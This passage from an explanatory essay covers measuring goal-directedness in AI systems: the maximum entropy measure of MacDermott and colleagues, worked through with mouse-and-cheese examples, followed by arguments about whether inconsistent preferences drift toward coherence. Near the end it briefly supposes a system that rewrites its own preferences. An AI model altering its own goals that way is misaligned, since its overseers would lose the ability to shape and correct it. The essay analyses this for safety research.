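An observer can also measure how well a goal explains what a system does, without using the axioms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behavior. This is close to Fernandez's idea. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes three steps.

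1. Choose a utility function that the system might be maximising.
2. For each level of expected utility that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as it can. In a single decision, such a policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is higher for more competent policies.
3. Take the β that predicts the system's actions best, and compare it with a random guess:

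goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions taken − log(1 / number of actions)

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and moves one way. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese an 80% chance. The average logarithm of the probability of what it actually does is −0.50, and for a random guess it is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Extending the same calculation to other mice, and to another possible goal, gives these scores:

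| Behaviour | Goal: getting the cheese | Goal: being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high on goal-directedness as the one that finds it, because it isn't avoiding the cheese by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish the first mouse's score from the second's. They also prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, since more decisions give more evidence of a goal.

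Shah's construction also applies to this measure. The mouse that always goes left is much like the twitching robot, and it gets the highest score if the observer picks the goal that suits it. But with the measure, the observer has to state the goal and can then see how much it explains. For a trained policy, the reward is a natural first guess at the goal, but the score has to come from situations unlike training. If the cheese had always been on the right in training, a mouse that had learned to go right would score 0.69 in training for the goal of getting the cheese, and 0 once the cheese could be on either side.

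The measure also doesn't require coherent choices between items. A policy that takes A over B, B over C and C over A scores zero for any utility function over the items alone. The wading bird's choices form such a cycle, but it gets the highest possible score for total energy.

The score also depends on what the system can perceive. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is right only 60% of the time. The mouse scores 0.02 if we model its movement as a response to the cheese's position, and 0.69 if we model it as a response to the smell. Similarly, a language model that fails a task may not have been aiming at the result, or may have been unable to reach it.

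MacDermott and colleagues describe a method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) that uses a system's behaviour to infer the probability that it is an agent and not "just a device". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites a paper on language models by Everitt and colleagues, *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025).

### Pursuing goals with inconsistent preferences

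People pursue long and difficult projects even though many of them violate independence in the Allais case. Grace takes this inconsistency as a sign that the pressure towards coherence isn't very strong, since it hasn't made people coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that human history is a weak guide to machines, because computers have quickly mastered things that took evolution far longer. She also suggests that some human inconsistency may have been useful, for instance when hypocrisy helps a social animal.

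An inconsistency does more harm when it concerns the agent's goal. In Grace's example, two people who want to go to different places take turns driving, so the car gets nowhere. If they agreed about the destination and disagreed about the radio, they would arrive on time. Similarly, an agent that earns 100 coins a day might have cyclic preferences over three kinds of fruit. If it meets a trader once a day and pays 1 coin for each of three swaps, it still keeps 97 coins. Its preferences are inconsistent, but a prediction that it will collect coins would still be correct.

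Training may leave many systems with inconsistent preferences about things the reward ignores, even though they pursue the rewarded result very effectively.

A commenter on *Is strong coherence anti natural*, a forum post, argues that this state wouldn't last. The commenter reasons that the parts of a system that share a purpose would achieve it more efficiently than the other parts could hinder them, so even a little coherence would eventually take over the system. The commenter adds that people are more coherent than other animals and that the trend is towards more coherence. Bales interprets the evidence on animals the opposite way.

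The argument about the seed is plausible if a system's parts obstruct one another and the winning part can change the others. A system that rewrote its own preferences might meet these conditions. In ordinary outcome training, however, the training algorithm makes the changes, and no part of the policy can rewrite the others.
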